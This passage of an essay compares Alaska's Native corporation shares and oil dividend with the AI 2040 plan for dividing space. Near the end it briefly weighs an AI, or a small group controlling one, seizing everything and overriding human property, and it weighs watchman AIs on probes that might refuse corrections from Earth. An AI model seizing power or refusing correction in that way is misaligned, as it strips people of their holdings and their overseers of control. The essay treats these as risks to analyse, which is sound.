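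But if she had promised next year's 100 units to the treaty's organisers, they would have a claim like that of the malaria clinic that hired nurses, no matter how far her credence in B had fallen.

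## Alaska's land shares and oil dividend

For about half a century, people in Alaska have held shares of two resources much larger than the donor's two-year budget, and other people have changed the terms of both. Alaska Natives own shares in companies that received land and money in 1971, and most residents of the state get a yearly payment from its oil wealth.

### The land settlement of 1971

The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867 but left the land claims of Alaska's Indian, Aleut and Eskimo peoples unresolved for more than a century, according to Jones's *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 (Public Law 92-203)*. Theories of first acquisition disagree about how strong such claims are, but Congress treated these as worth paying for. The act became law on 18 December 1971 and extinguished the claims in exchange for about 44 million acres and almost $1 billion, which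 went to new companies that the Natives would own.

*Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the exchange worked. The government divided Alaska into 12 regions, each with its own corporation, and many villages formed smaller ones. Everyone with at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry who was alive on 18 December 1971 could enrol, and generally received 100 shares in a regional corporation. People born later did not qualify, although Congress had extinguished the claims of the whole people.

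Congress divided the money by enrolment, at about $12,400 per person, but did not divide the land that way. Doyon, in the interior, was due about 1,350 acres for each original shareholder, and Sealaska, in the southeast, about 37. To narrow the gap, Congress required the 12 corporations to pool 70 percent of their earnings from timber and minerals on the land and divide it by enrolment.

Shortly before the president signed the Act, delegates of the Alaska Federation of Natives, which had lobbied for a settlement, voted to accept the terms on behalf of tens of thousands of people who had no ballot of their own. GAO describes a much narrower vote, in which Natives living outside Alaska could choose to form a thirteenth corporation. It received a portion of the money but no land, and has been insolvent since 2007. Neither children nor people not yet born had a say in the settlement. People born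 later lost whatever claim they would have had to the land, and could get shares only by inheritance or gift from a relative.

### A ban on selling that did not expire

Shareholders originally could not sell their shares for 20 years. The 1971 Act had assured them that they could sell at fair value from 1991, according to a document in the Reagan Library. The law journal article *Issuing New Stock in Ancsa Corporations* reports that Native leaders persuaded Congress to keep the restrictions as 1991 approached. Under amendments that became law in February 1988, the shares cannot be sold unless a corporation's shareholders vote to lift the ban. Creditors cannot seize the shares either.

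The ban prevents a family from losing its part in the land when one member needs cash in a bad year. But it also took away an option the law had promised to shareholders who planned to sell in 1991, because other people had changed their minds about what was good for shareholders. The amended law, as published on GovInfo, softens this a little by giving some shareholders who vote to end the ban and are outvoted a right to demand payment for their shares.

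The shareholder's stock is therefore safer than Ruth's units, but the shareholder is less free to use it. The same would be true of shares in space if their holders could not sell them.

### Admitting the later-born

Congress also let the corporations issue new shares. It declared in the amendments' findings, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, that each corporation's shareholders must be allowed to decide whether Natives born after the cutoff should take part. The law now permits new shares for these later-born Natives and their descendants, for people who missed the original enrolment, and for Natives who have reached 65.

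By 2012, shareholders of five corporations had voted to admit younger members, and by 2024 the number had risen to six. Sealaska, one of the earliest, created a class of shares for descendants in 2007. In 2022 its shareholders also voted to drop the requirement of one-quarter Native ancestry, according to the radio station KTOO (2022). Angela Michaud, the first person to enrol after that vote, had owned one share, a gift from her grandmother. She received 100 more to hold for life, and her four children can enrol when they come of age.

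Bristol Bay and Bering Straits followed on 4 October 2025, which brought the total to eight of the 12. Both now offer descendants *life-estate* shares, which go back to the corporation when the holder dies. Original shares can still pass from parent to child.

| | Bristol Bay | Bering Straits |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour | about 86% | 80% |
| Shares for each descendant | 20 | 50 |
| Possible new shareholders | up to 12,000 | about 16,600 in five years |
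| Original shares as a portion of all shares afterwards | about 69% | about 43% |

The last row is a rough calculation. Bristol Bay began with about 5,400 shareholders and so about 540,000 shares. Giving 20 shares each to 12,000 descendants would add 240,000. If every share paid the same and the total payout did not grow, a woman with 100 original shares would receive 31 percent less. The total would have to rise by 44 percent to keep her payment the same. Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* (2025) told voters that the number of shareholders would probably triple from almost 8,300 within five years, and that distributions per share might fall. The corporation's original shares could soon carry less than half the votes.

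The corporations have tried to limit the cost to existing shareholders. Bristol Bay's chief executive, Jason Metrokin, said in KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025) that the corporation chose 20 shares partly to limit this cost and aims to keep existing dividends growing. At Bering Straits, people who enrol in 2026 will get their shares in early 2027 and no payment before then. Its board has also added another $7.5 million to a trust fund, now about $95 million, to help pay more people.

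It took a long time for a majority of shareholders to favour open enrolment. Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024) reports surveys in which 27 percent supported it in 1984, 47 percent in 1994 and 69 percent in 2014, though in 2014 half said their support depended on benefits not suffering. By 2024 support had reached 72 percent in a poll that also included descendants. Around 60 percent of shareholders now hold shares they inherited or received as gifts, and many of them may have siblings or cousins who have none.

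A change of opinion did reduce people's shares here, at least as a fraction of the whole. A Bristol Bay shareholder who voted no still has her 100 shares, but they are a smaller part of the company because most of the others came to think that descendants belonged in it. She has less to complain about than Ruth would if Omar moved 30 of her units, because she could argue against the plan and vote her shares, and the plan diluted everyone's original shares at the same rate, including its supporters'.

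The descendants without shares had a better complaint, because they could not vote on their own admission. It depended on the generosity of shareholders who would bear the cost, and it still does in the regions that have not opened their rolls. Letting only existing shareholders decide is a serious defect in the procedure when the dispute is about who should hold shares.

### The oil fund

In 1967 companies found a vast oil field on state land at Prudhoe Bay. Alaska's budget in 1969 was $124 million, and by 1981 its oil revenue was $3.7 billion a year. Governor Jay Hammond thought money from a resource that would run out belonged to future generations as well as his own. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income, and the state may use this principal only for income-earning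 investments.

The legislature may spend what the investments earn, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from those earnings. A formula in state law takes 21 percent of the fund's total net income over five years and divides half of that among everyone eligible. That 21 percent is slightly more than an average year's income, so the formula would pay out about half an average year's income.

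Since 2017, legislators have set the dividend in budget negotiations instead of following the formula, according to Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). Residents received $1,702 in 2024, including about $298 of energy relief, and $1,000 in 2025. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls the 2025 payment the smallest in the state's history after adjusting for inflation. The governor had proposed about $3,900. In 2026, nearly 600,000 people qualified for $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. In *The Friday column*, Keithley (2026), who campaigns against the cuts, puts the amount under the formula at roughly $3,900 again.

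The rest of the money helps pay for state government. The fund held $83 billion in 2025 and covers 50 to 60 percent of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). A resident with a small dividend may get part of the difference back in schools and roads.

### Zobel: no extra share for early arrivals

The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050, and someone with one year of residence $50. In Nozick's terms, the rule was both patterned and historical. Residents who had arrived in 1978 sued, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court struck the plan down under the Equal Protection Clause.

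Alaska gave three reasons for paying longer-term residents more: it would encourage people to stay, give them a reason to manage the fund prudently, and reward them for what they had contributed to the state. On the second point, Alaska argued that people who expected to split the income equally with a growing population might press for quick, risky returns. The court answered that the first two reasons could not justify counting the 21 years before the law existed, because no payment can change how long someone stayed in the past. It rejected the third reason entirely, because a state that could reward past contributions in this way could also scale university fees or taxes by length of residence, and so divide its citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes."

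The justices disagreed about that last step. Justice O'Connor saw nothing inherently wrong with rewarding people who had endured years of hardship, but she voted against the plan because it burdened Americans who wanted to settle in Alaska. She also thought years of residence were a poor measure of contribution, since the state would have paid long-standing residents who had contributed nothing. Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that Alaska had better reason than perhaps any other state to recognise what its residents had done. O'Connor's argument seems the strongest, since newcomers had helped to build the pipeline that made the dividend possible, as one Alaskan legislator complained during the debate.

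Alaska then paid everyone the same, starting with $1,000 in 1982. Citizens' shares of the dividend cannot depend on when they arrived or were born, whereas shares in the Native corporations at first depended entirely on this. The purposes of the two laws explain part of the difference. The oil belonged to the state, and so to all its citizens, while the corporations' land was payment for claims that only some citizens had. That is a reason to deny shares in Bristol Bay's corporation to a newcomer from Texas, but not to a shareholder's younger sister.

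### Wielechowski: no claim to next year's dividend

In 2016 the legislature followed the formula and set aside an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut this to about $696 million, and each resident received $1,022, about half what they had expected. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued.

The state constitution forbids legislators to *dedicate* revenue, which means reserving it for a purpose in advance. Its framers wanted legislators to consider the case for funding every programme each year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for the Permanent Fund and directed the fund's income into the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law." Wielechowski argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should go to residents automatically and no governor could veto it.

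In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. It read the exception as covering the money that the constitution directs into the fund, not the income that comes out. The phrase about other laws allows the legislature to keep the income in a separate account, as it does, but not to promise it to anyone for years ahead. The judges found no sign in the ballot summary, the newspapers or the governor's own column that voters in 1976 had meant to give legislators so large a power. Unless voters amend the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs." The court expressly declined to consider whether the dividend was good policy.

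A resident is therefore in much the same position as a researcher with a yearly grant. Once legislators have approved this year's money and officials have found her eligible, the state should pay her. She has no claim to any particular sum next year, even though state law still contains a formula for calculating it.

### An asset and a payment

| What might change | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| The fund's principal | Alaska's voters, by amending the constitution |
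| The yearly dividend | The legislature, subject to the governor's veto |
| The ban on selling Native corporation shares | Each corporation's shareholders, or Congress |
| The fraction of a corporation that 100 shares represent | Its shareholders, by admitting new members |

A share in an asset gives its holder more than a yearly payment does. If Bristol Bay's corporation paid nothing for a year, its shareholders would still own the company and whatever it had retained, and they could vote out the directors. They keep their shares if they move to Seattle, and they can leave original shares to their children. If legislators set the oil dividend at zero, residents would have nothing from that year to keep or bequeath. Residents also stop qualifying for the dividend if they leave Alaska for good. Owning shares still carries risk, because a corporation can fail, as the thirteenth corporation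 did.

In each row, the people who can make the change answer to the holders, though not always very closely. Legislators seem to feel this pressure. The *Juneau Empire* reported in 2025 that, since 2020, they had approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Congress depends far less on Alaska Natives, who are a tiny part of the national electorate, and in 1988 it acted on their leaders' requests rather than on a vote of all the shareholders.

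Nobody in either system may cut a person's share because the public thinks less of how she lives. Suppose most Alaskans came to believe that fishing for one's own food was backward. A man who fished for his food would still have his 100 shares and receive the same dividend as a banker. Legislators might reduce his dividend to fund schools, but they would reduce the banker's by the same amount. Eligibility for new shares depends on ancestry, age and missed enrolment. A resident does seem to lose her dividend for some criminal convictions, though these concern what she did. The evidence is that the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division invites people whose convictions a court has overturned to apply for past payments (*2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

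The older land claims had less protection. GAO notes that Congress wanted to settle them without creating reservations or any permanent racially defined institutions, and chose business corporations instead. Outsiders' opinions about how Native people should organise their lives thus helped determine what Native people received for their land.

### Larger and longer divisions

Neither institution has lasted long enough to be much evidence about a division meant to endure for thousands or millions of years. The settlement is 55 years old this month, and Congress rewrote its rule on selling shares within the first 20 years. If anything, this suggests that people soon find reasons to change terms that seemed settled.

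Both institutions also depend on courts with authority over the parties. The newcomers in *Zobel* lost in Alaska's highest court and won only because they could appeal to a federal court. If every government were a party to the division, someone with the same complaint might have no court to appeal to.

Later holders may not be as generous as Bristol Bay's shareholders, who expected their company to keep growing and so could hope to admit 12,000 people without reducing their own dividends. Holders of a resource that could not grow would have to give something up for each newcomer. Bristol Bay's shareholders were also admitting their own children, grandchildren, nieces and nephews, and did so only after four decades of discussion.

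## The AI 2040 plan for dividing space

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues published in July 2026, includes a proposal for dividing up space. Bristol Bay's shareholders could hope that their company would grow along with its membership, but nobody can make more galaxies, and the division might last as long as the stars do. Critics have since argued over whether people should be able to sell their shares, how much of space to hand out at once, and whether the owners' titles would survive.

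### A ticket for everyone

*AI 2040* is a detailed scenario showing what its authors think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and the world delays it until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover what happens afterwards. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because it worried about how Washington policymakers would react to a discussion of which type of auction should determine who gets how many galaxies.

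In the epilogue of *AI 2040*, delegates negotiate a treaty for space, and everyone receives tickets, which are sellable claims to parts of space. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, puts each person's expected share at a ten-billionth of everything people could ever reach, or two galaxies if about 20 billion are reachable. Rules against slavery and torture would apply everywhere, though according to the supplement, it might take advanced AI to work out exactly what they forbid.

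An early critic of the plan, who would leave most of space unallocated for now, reports that its epilogue describes giving 10 percent of the resources to people who have behaved altruistically. By the same account, the supplement considers making people wait before they may sell their claims, although it calls this somewhat paternalistic. It also raises the possibility of releasing space in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium, and so on.

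### What the law allows today

No government can currently issue such tickets on its own authority, because a state can hardly give its citizens title to a planet it is not allowed to own. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, China and Russia have all joined, forbids nations from appropriating outer space or a celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.

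The position of private companies is less clear. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) notes that current agreements do not settle whether a company may claim territory on the Moon for its own use, or own the minerals it extracts there. Since 2015, American law has let citizens own what they extract, but this is different from owning the place it came from. Sandler's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) warns that companies may miss out on investment while resource ownership lacks a stable legal foundation.

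According to Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, the Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon the heritage of all mankind and requires an international regime to manage its resources and share them among all countries. The United States, China and Russia have never joined it. A United Nations working group has until 2027 to consider whether the world needs further rules on space resources. In a presentation, O'Brien proposed giving companies property rights in return for public obligations, and putting off deciding how to share the money because states are at an impasse over it.

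The United States has meanwhile become more assertive. Dinner (2026), in *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation*, reports that the president has claimed a right for Americans to develop and settle the solar system under American law. A settlement that shut everyone else out of a large area would be hard to reconcile with the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

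Governments could agree to change the treaty, but for now nobody has a title to another star system that a new division would have to respect. Ruth had her 60 units before Omar changed his mind about charities, whereas the Andromeda galaxy is more like the manna on their doorstep. The lack of existing titles weakens the case for letting present wealth determine who gets the galaxy.

### Old money and new galaxies

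The critic mainly objects that present wealth would determine how space is divided, because people could trade claims in space for money, houses and company shares on Earth.

If all the reachable galaxies together sold for as much as everything people now own, roughly $500 trillion, each galaxy would cost $25,000. Someone with average wealth, about $60,000, could afford two, and someone with $500 billion could afford 20 million.

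The critic argues that even a person with a whole galaxy could have reason to want more, because more energy could let her live longer. If she could live for as long as her resources lasted, she might live about 1,000 times as long with 1,000 galaxies as with one, and extra years of life may not lose their value as quickly as extra rooms in a mansion. This is a fair point if people want to live that long and would use their energy to do so. Cohen's worry about Chamberlain and the arena seems stronger because it does not depend on how long anybody wants to live. People who own millions of galaxies could set the terms on which everyone else trades, travels and defends themselves.

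The critic compares the tickets to the vouchers for shares in state companies that Russians received in the 1990s. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. The reader who estimated the size of a ticket doubts that this would happen with galaxies, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. If every holder wanted $1 million, all $500 trillion of that money would buy only 500 million of the 10 billion tickets. But buyers would start with the people who cared least about their tickets. Someone who sees no use for a galaxy that a probe could not reach for a million years might accept $25,000, or much less.

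Ticket holders in the scenario would also be far richer than the Russians were, so few would have to sell a galaxy to cover living expenses. Astral Codex Ten describes a citizen's dividend that rises from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

The ticket is a grant of capital and the dividend is an income payment, so, as in Alaska, the ticket is safer from budget cuts. But someone who gambles away her ticket has lost it for good, while someone who wastes one year's dividend still receives the next. A dividend can also include people born later without taking anything back from ticket holders. A person with both would be much safer than a person with only one, though the dividend would do little to stop ownership of space from becoming concentrated.

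Expecting a permanent division could also do harm before the division happened. People who think they will keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives have a reason to take reckless risks to get rich first, and to fight safety rules that might delay their profits. According to the critic, the supplement identifies a similar danger, that people who expect bargaining power to decide the division will compete for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. Some people already plan to buy parts of space. Landymore (2026), in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies*, reports that the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner said he was saving to buy galaxies.

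The 10 percent for altruists might offset this incentive a little, but the critic expects people to game it. Somebody would also have to decide which conduct was altruistic, and that judgment depends on moral views that may change. If the judges of 2040 thought that insects did not matter, someone like Leila, who spent years studying whether insects suffer, might get nothing. If later judges disagreed, they could not correct the mistake without taking galaxies from the people who had won them.

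### A ban on selling

The critic's first remedy is to make the shares *inalienable*, meaning that holders cannot transfer them. Alaska's ban on selling Native corporation shares is weaker because shareholders can vote to lift it. The critic would also ban using galaxies as loan collateral or leasing them for a thousand years, because either would have nearly the same effect as a sale. Many countries already forbid people to sell their organs, and American law stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits.

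The obvious objection to making shares inalienable is that this blocks trades that would help both sides. Suppose Ruth and Omar each hold 60 star systems, 30 near Earth and 30 far away. Ruth wants her descendants to live close enough to visit one another, so she values a nearby system at 10 and a distant one at 1. Omar wants as many people as possible to have good lives and values every system at 1. At the start, Ruth's holdings are worth 330 to her and Omar's are worth 60 to him. If Omar gives her 20 nearby systems for her 30 distant ones, Ruth's holdings rise to 500 and Omar's to 70.

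The critic answers that the law already forbids people to sell themselves into slavery, even willingly, and that nearly everyone would find some use for a share, such as mining it and sending the output home. The comparison with slavery is weak, because Omar gives up none of his freedom when he swaps some star systems for others. As for mining, Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so its output would take at least that many years to reach an owner on Earth.

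Trades like Ruth and Omar's may matter a great deal. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argued in 2025 that trade among people with different values is the most likely route to a very good future. They doubted that everyone would agree on the correct moral view and act on it. But if people want different things, each may be able to get most of what they want by giving up things they care about less, so a minority with good values might still achieve a lot.

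Lasting holdings support trade in two ways. Omar will give up nearby systems only if he can count on keeping the distant ones, which his probes may take thousands of years to reach. People with unusual values also need something of their own to offer, or others have no reason to bargain with them. Lasting holdings are not enough, though, because an owner might threaten to do something horrible with her systems unless others meet her demands. A ban on torture would remove some of the worst threats if somebody enforced it.

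Free sale can undermine this kind of trade as well as support it. If a few rich people buy most of the tickets before anyone settles the stars, later bargains will represent almost no one else's values. A narrower ban than the critic's might work better. People could exchange claims in space for each other, but not for assets on Earth. Ruth and Omar could then make their swap, and no one could legally use a fortune from 2040 to buy either of them out. People would try to evade the rule, for instance by secretly paying someone to accept a bad swap, so officials would have to check exchanges that looked very uneven.

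### Keeping one's values fixed

Some readers of *AI 2040* worry mainly about what the owners of space would do with it. One objects to giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replies that the obvious alternative is an all-out contest to decide whose values win, and that agreements to live and let live have worked better than most other deals. The second reader also expects settlers' beliefs to change within a few thousand years at most, and probably within a few hundred.

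Another commenter asks what would stop a believer from telling an AI to keep her faithful, and others from doing the same to show their loyalty. Past settlers' beliefs changed because they could not fully control their own later thoughts or their children's. A competent AI might give people that control, and a lasting share would then protect a fixed doctrine as well as a person. The second reader suggests a general rule that nobody may make a permanent commitment without some understanding of what they are giving up.

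Such a rule would help with a person's own commitments, but it would do less for her children, who would grow up among neighbours whose AIs had already settled the matter. A right to leave, which the same reader mentions, seems more important for them. But that right would be of little use to someone who had nowhere to go because every other system already had an owner, so somebody would need to keep places open.

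### Leaving most of space for later

The critic's second remedy is to allocate only the first 1,000 light-years now. A future competition or civic process would allocate each later shell, another 1,000 light-years deep. This would leave far more undecided than the supplement's staged release. The first shell contains very roughly ten million stars, while the Milky Way has at least 100 billion and is one of some 20 billion reachable galaxies.

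People would lose almost nothing at first by leaving the second shell unassigned, because a probe launched today would take at least 1,000 years to get there. The expansion of the universe permanently carries some distant galaxies out of reach, but only about one in five billion each year. If nobody sent probes to other galaxies for a century, about 400 of the 20 billion would move out of reach. More could be lost under the supplement's schedule if each wait were ten times as long as the one before. The last tenth would then remain unassigned for ten billion years, and much of it would be out of reach by then.

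Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* supports the general idea. Its suggestions for keeping options open include delaying decisions about space governance and making new arrangements for global government explicitly temporary. Dividing space in several rounds would also let people correct a bad procedure before the next round, which they couldn't do if everything were divided at once.

Delay would be most valuable if people could expect to know much more later. One commenter asks why the delegates in the scenario do not have their AI assistants work out what an ideal civilisation would look like before negotiating the treaty. The AI Futures Project replies that the AIs might well be able to solve nearly all such problems and that people should mostly hand the questions to them by that point. It admits that making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and that it should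 have thought about this more carefully. If the AIs are that good, it seems a mistake to distribute most of space before hearing their answers, and if they aren't, the delegates still don't know enough to divide it permanently.

The early winners may also win the later rounds. Someone who has used her first galaxy to make herself cleverer would have an advantage in any contest for a second, and the critic accepts that the rules would have to adjust for this. Those who hold power in a thousand years might also keep the unallocated regions for themselves. If they took a region that someone already had title to, she could at least complain that it was hers, but no particular person has a claim to an unallocated region.

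### Whether titles would survive

All these proposals assume that people will still have enforceable property after superintelligence arrives. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes this assumption to "a huge lack of imagination for the future" and mocks the idea that shares in OpenAI will soon be tradable for moons and galaxies.

The doubt is serious. Ruth's title to her 60 units protects her because courts and police are stronger than Omar. If an AI became stronger than every court and did not care about human property, a ticket to a galaxy would not protect its holder. The same would be true if a small group controlled such an AI and decided to keep everything. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* argues that the head of an AI company would be very unlikely to try this, since he would have to reprogram the AI secretly and risk prison when he could accept an enormous fortune instead. Another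 answers that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people, and that a company's staff might go along with their leader if he gave them a plausible excuse.

*AI 2040* avoids the problem by assuming that its plan succeeds. Astral Codex Ten explains that people in the scenario hand final control over weapons to AIs only once they are very certain that the AIs share human values, and that human governments continue to make policy. We can therefore learn little from the space plan about what to do if that effort fails. The space plan still has a purpose, because people would need some way to divide space if the effort succeeded.

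Titles could also fail more gradually. If the first owners got their galaxies for almost nothing, a government a thousand years later might declare the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes. A division that most people regarded as legitimate would give later rulers less of an excuse to do this. So owners who want to keep their galaxies have a selfish reason to care whether others think the division was fair.

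### A nightwatchman on every probe

Distance makes enforcement harder even if everything goes well on Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers what it calls galactic anarchy, a future in which people across space set up whatever kind of society they like. On Earth, a state can deter theft by punishing thieves afterwards. But if an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years. A call for help from Andromeda would take 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way, and a rescue party would need at least as long to reach Andromeda.

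The proposal, from August 2026, is to police space settlers by putting a superintelligent AI on every probe. The AI would watch what people did and prevent serious violations before they happened. The name comes from Nozick's nightwatchman state, which only protects people against violence, theft and fraud.

Such an AI could make a share in space almost as secure as Ruth's 60 units, and it could enforce a ban on torture where no human court could. It would also be an extremely effective tool for lock-in. Suppose the watchmen left Earth with a definition of torture that omitted some kind of suffering people discovered only later. Earth could send a correction, but each watchman would have to decide whether to trust it. If the watchmen accepted new rules from Earth, anyone who seized the transmitter could rule every settlement, but if they refused all new rules, the mistake would last forever.

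One way to reduce the danger is to give the watchmen as few rules as possible. A ban on invading occupied systems is much safer to make permanent than a list of who owns each galaxy. But a strict nightwatchman would still enforce the whole list, because protecting property is one of its few jobs. If the richest people of 2040 had bought most of the galaxies, it would protect their purchases against every later generation. It might be better for the watchmen to protect people and the places where they live, and to let claims to empty space expire unless a later assembly renewed them.

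### Sixty systems each and a reserve

Each proposal can be applied to only part of space. Suppose ten people, including Ruth and Omar, divide 1,000 star systems. Each receives 60 as a personal share that the others may not take. The remaining 400 form a reserve, and a council in which everyone has one vote decides how to use 100 of them each century.

The council is 60 percent confident in a theory on which people should settle the stars and fill them with good lives, and 40 percent confident in one on which they should leave other worlds untouched. It hedges proportionally, so in the first century it settles 60 systems and leaves 40 alone. By the second century its confidence has shifted to 30 percent in the first theory and 70 percent in the second, so it settles 30 systems and leaves 70 alone. Ruth may settle all of her own systems throughout, even if everybody else comes to think this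 is wrong.

| What happens | Ruth's 60 systems | The reserve, after the first century |
|---|---|---|
| The council's credences change | She keeps them | The next 100 systems follow the new credences |
| Ten more people are born | They get nothing unless she gives them something | The council can give them up to 30 systems each |
| A faction seizes the council | She keeps them if someone still enforces her title | The faction controls all 300 systems |
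| Ruth wastes her systems | Nobody may take them away | The council can still use the reserve well |

Her personal share protects her from other people's opinions, but it also prevents others from correcting her mistakes and leaves nothing for people who arrive late. The council can use the reserve to correct mistakes and admit newcomers, but the reserve is limited. If the council gives each of the ten newcomers 30 systems, it has none left for settlement, preservation or the next generation.

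The earlier calculation about the donor's precommitment also helps show when the reserve should stay open. Suppose again that a system does 1 unit of good only if the council uses it as the true theory recommends. If the council commits all 400 systems at once in a 60/40 split, it can expect 52 units from every 100 systems, or 208 in all. If it commits only 100 systems and then learns which theory is true, it can expect 52 units from those and 300 from the rest, or 352. If a faction might seize the council before then and waste the other 300 systems, keeping the reserve open is still better as long as the chance of seizure is below 48 percent. A watchman that made seizure very unlikely would let the council wait much longer, but only if the watchman did not also freeze the council's decisions.

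Copying would be a subtler way to take over. Suppose people can make digital copies of themselves, and Omar makes 90 just before the division. Now 100 people share the 600 personal systems, so each gets 6. Omar and his copies together hold 546, and Ruth's share falls from 60 to 6.

If he makes the copies after the division, Ruth keeps her 60, and the 91 Omars have to live on his original 60. The reserve is in more danger, because the copies have 91 of the 100 votes and could award themselves every system the council has not yet used.

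The critic suggests counting all the copies of a person as one. This works well on the first day, when the copies agree about everything. But a copy who has lived apart from Omar for 50 years has his own friends, plans and opinions, and it would be hard to justify denying him a vote because of how he was created. Omar could also avoid the rule by raising 90 children to think as he does. The critic thinks that forcing children to share one's values violates their rights, but a council would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary strict upbringing.

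Another rule would require whoever creates a person to provide for him. Omar would have to give each copy part of his own 60 systems and split his single vote among them, so he would gain nothing by copying himself. The rule is harsher on the copies, who did not ask to exist and would each have less than one system. It would also give an only child more voting power and land than a child with nine siblings if it were applied to ordinary families.

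Whichever rule the ten people choose, they cannot leave it entirely to the council's current majority. If they did, Omar's copies could vote to keep their own votes. Ruth would need a claim to a fair say that the council could not revise, even if she had agreed to let it revise everything else about the reserve.
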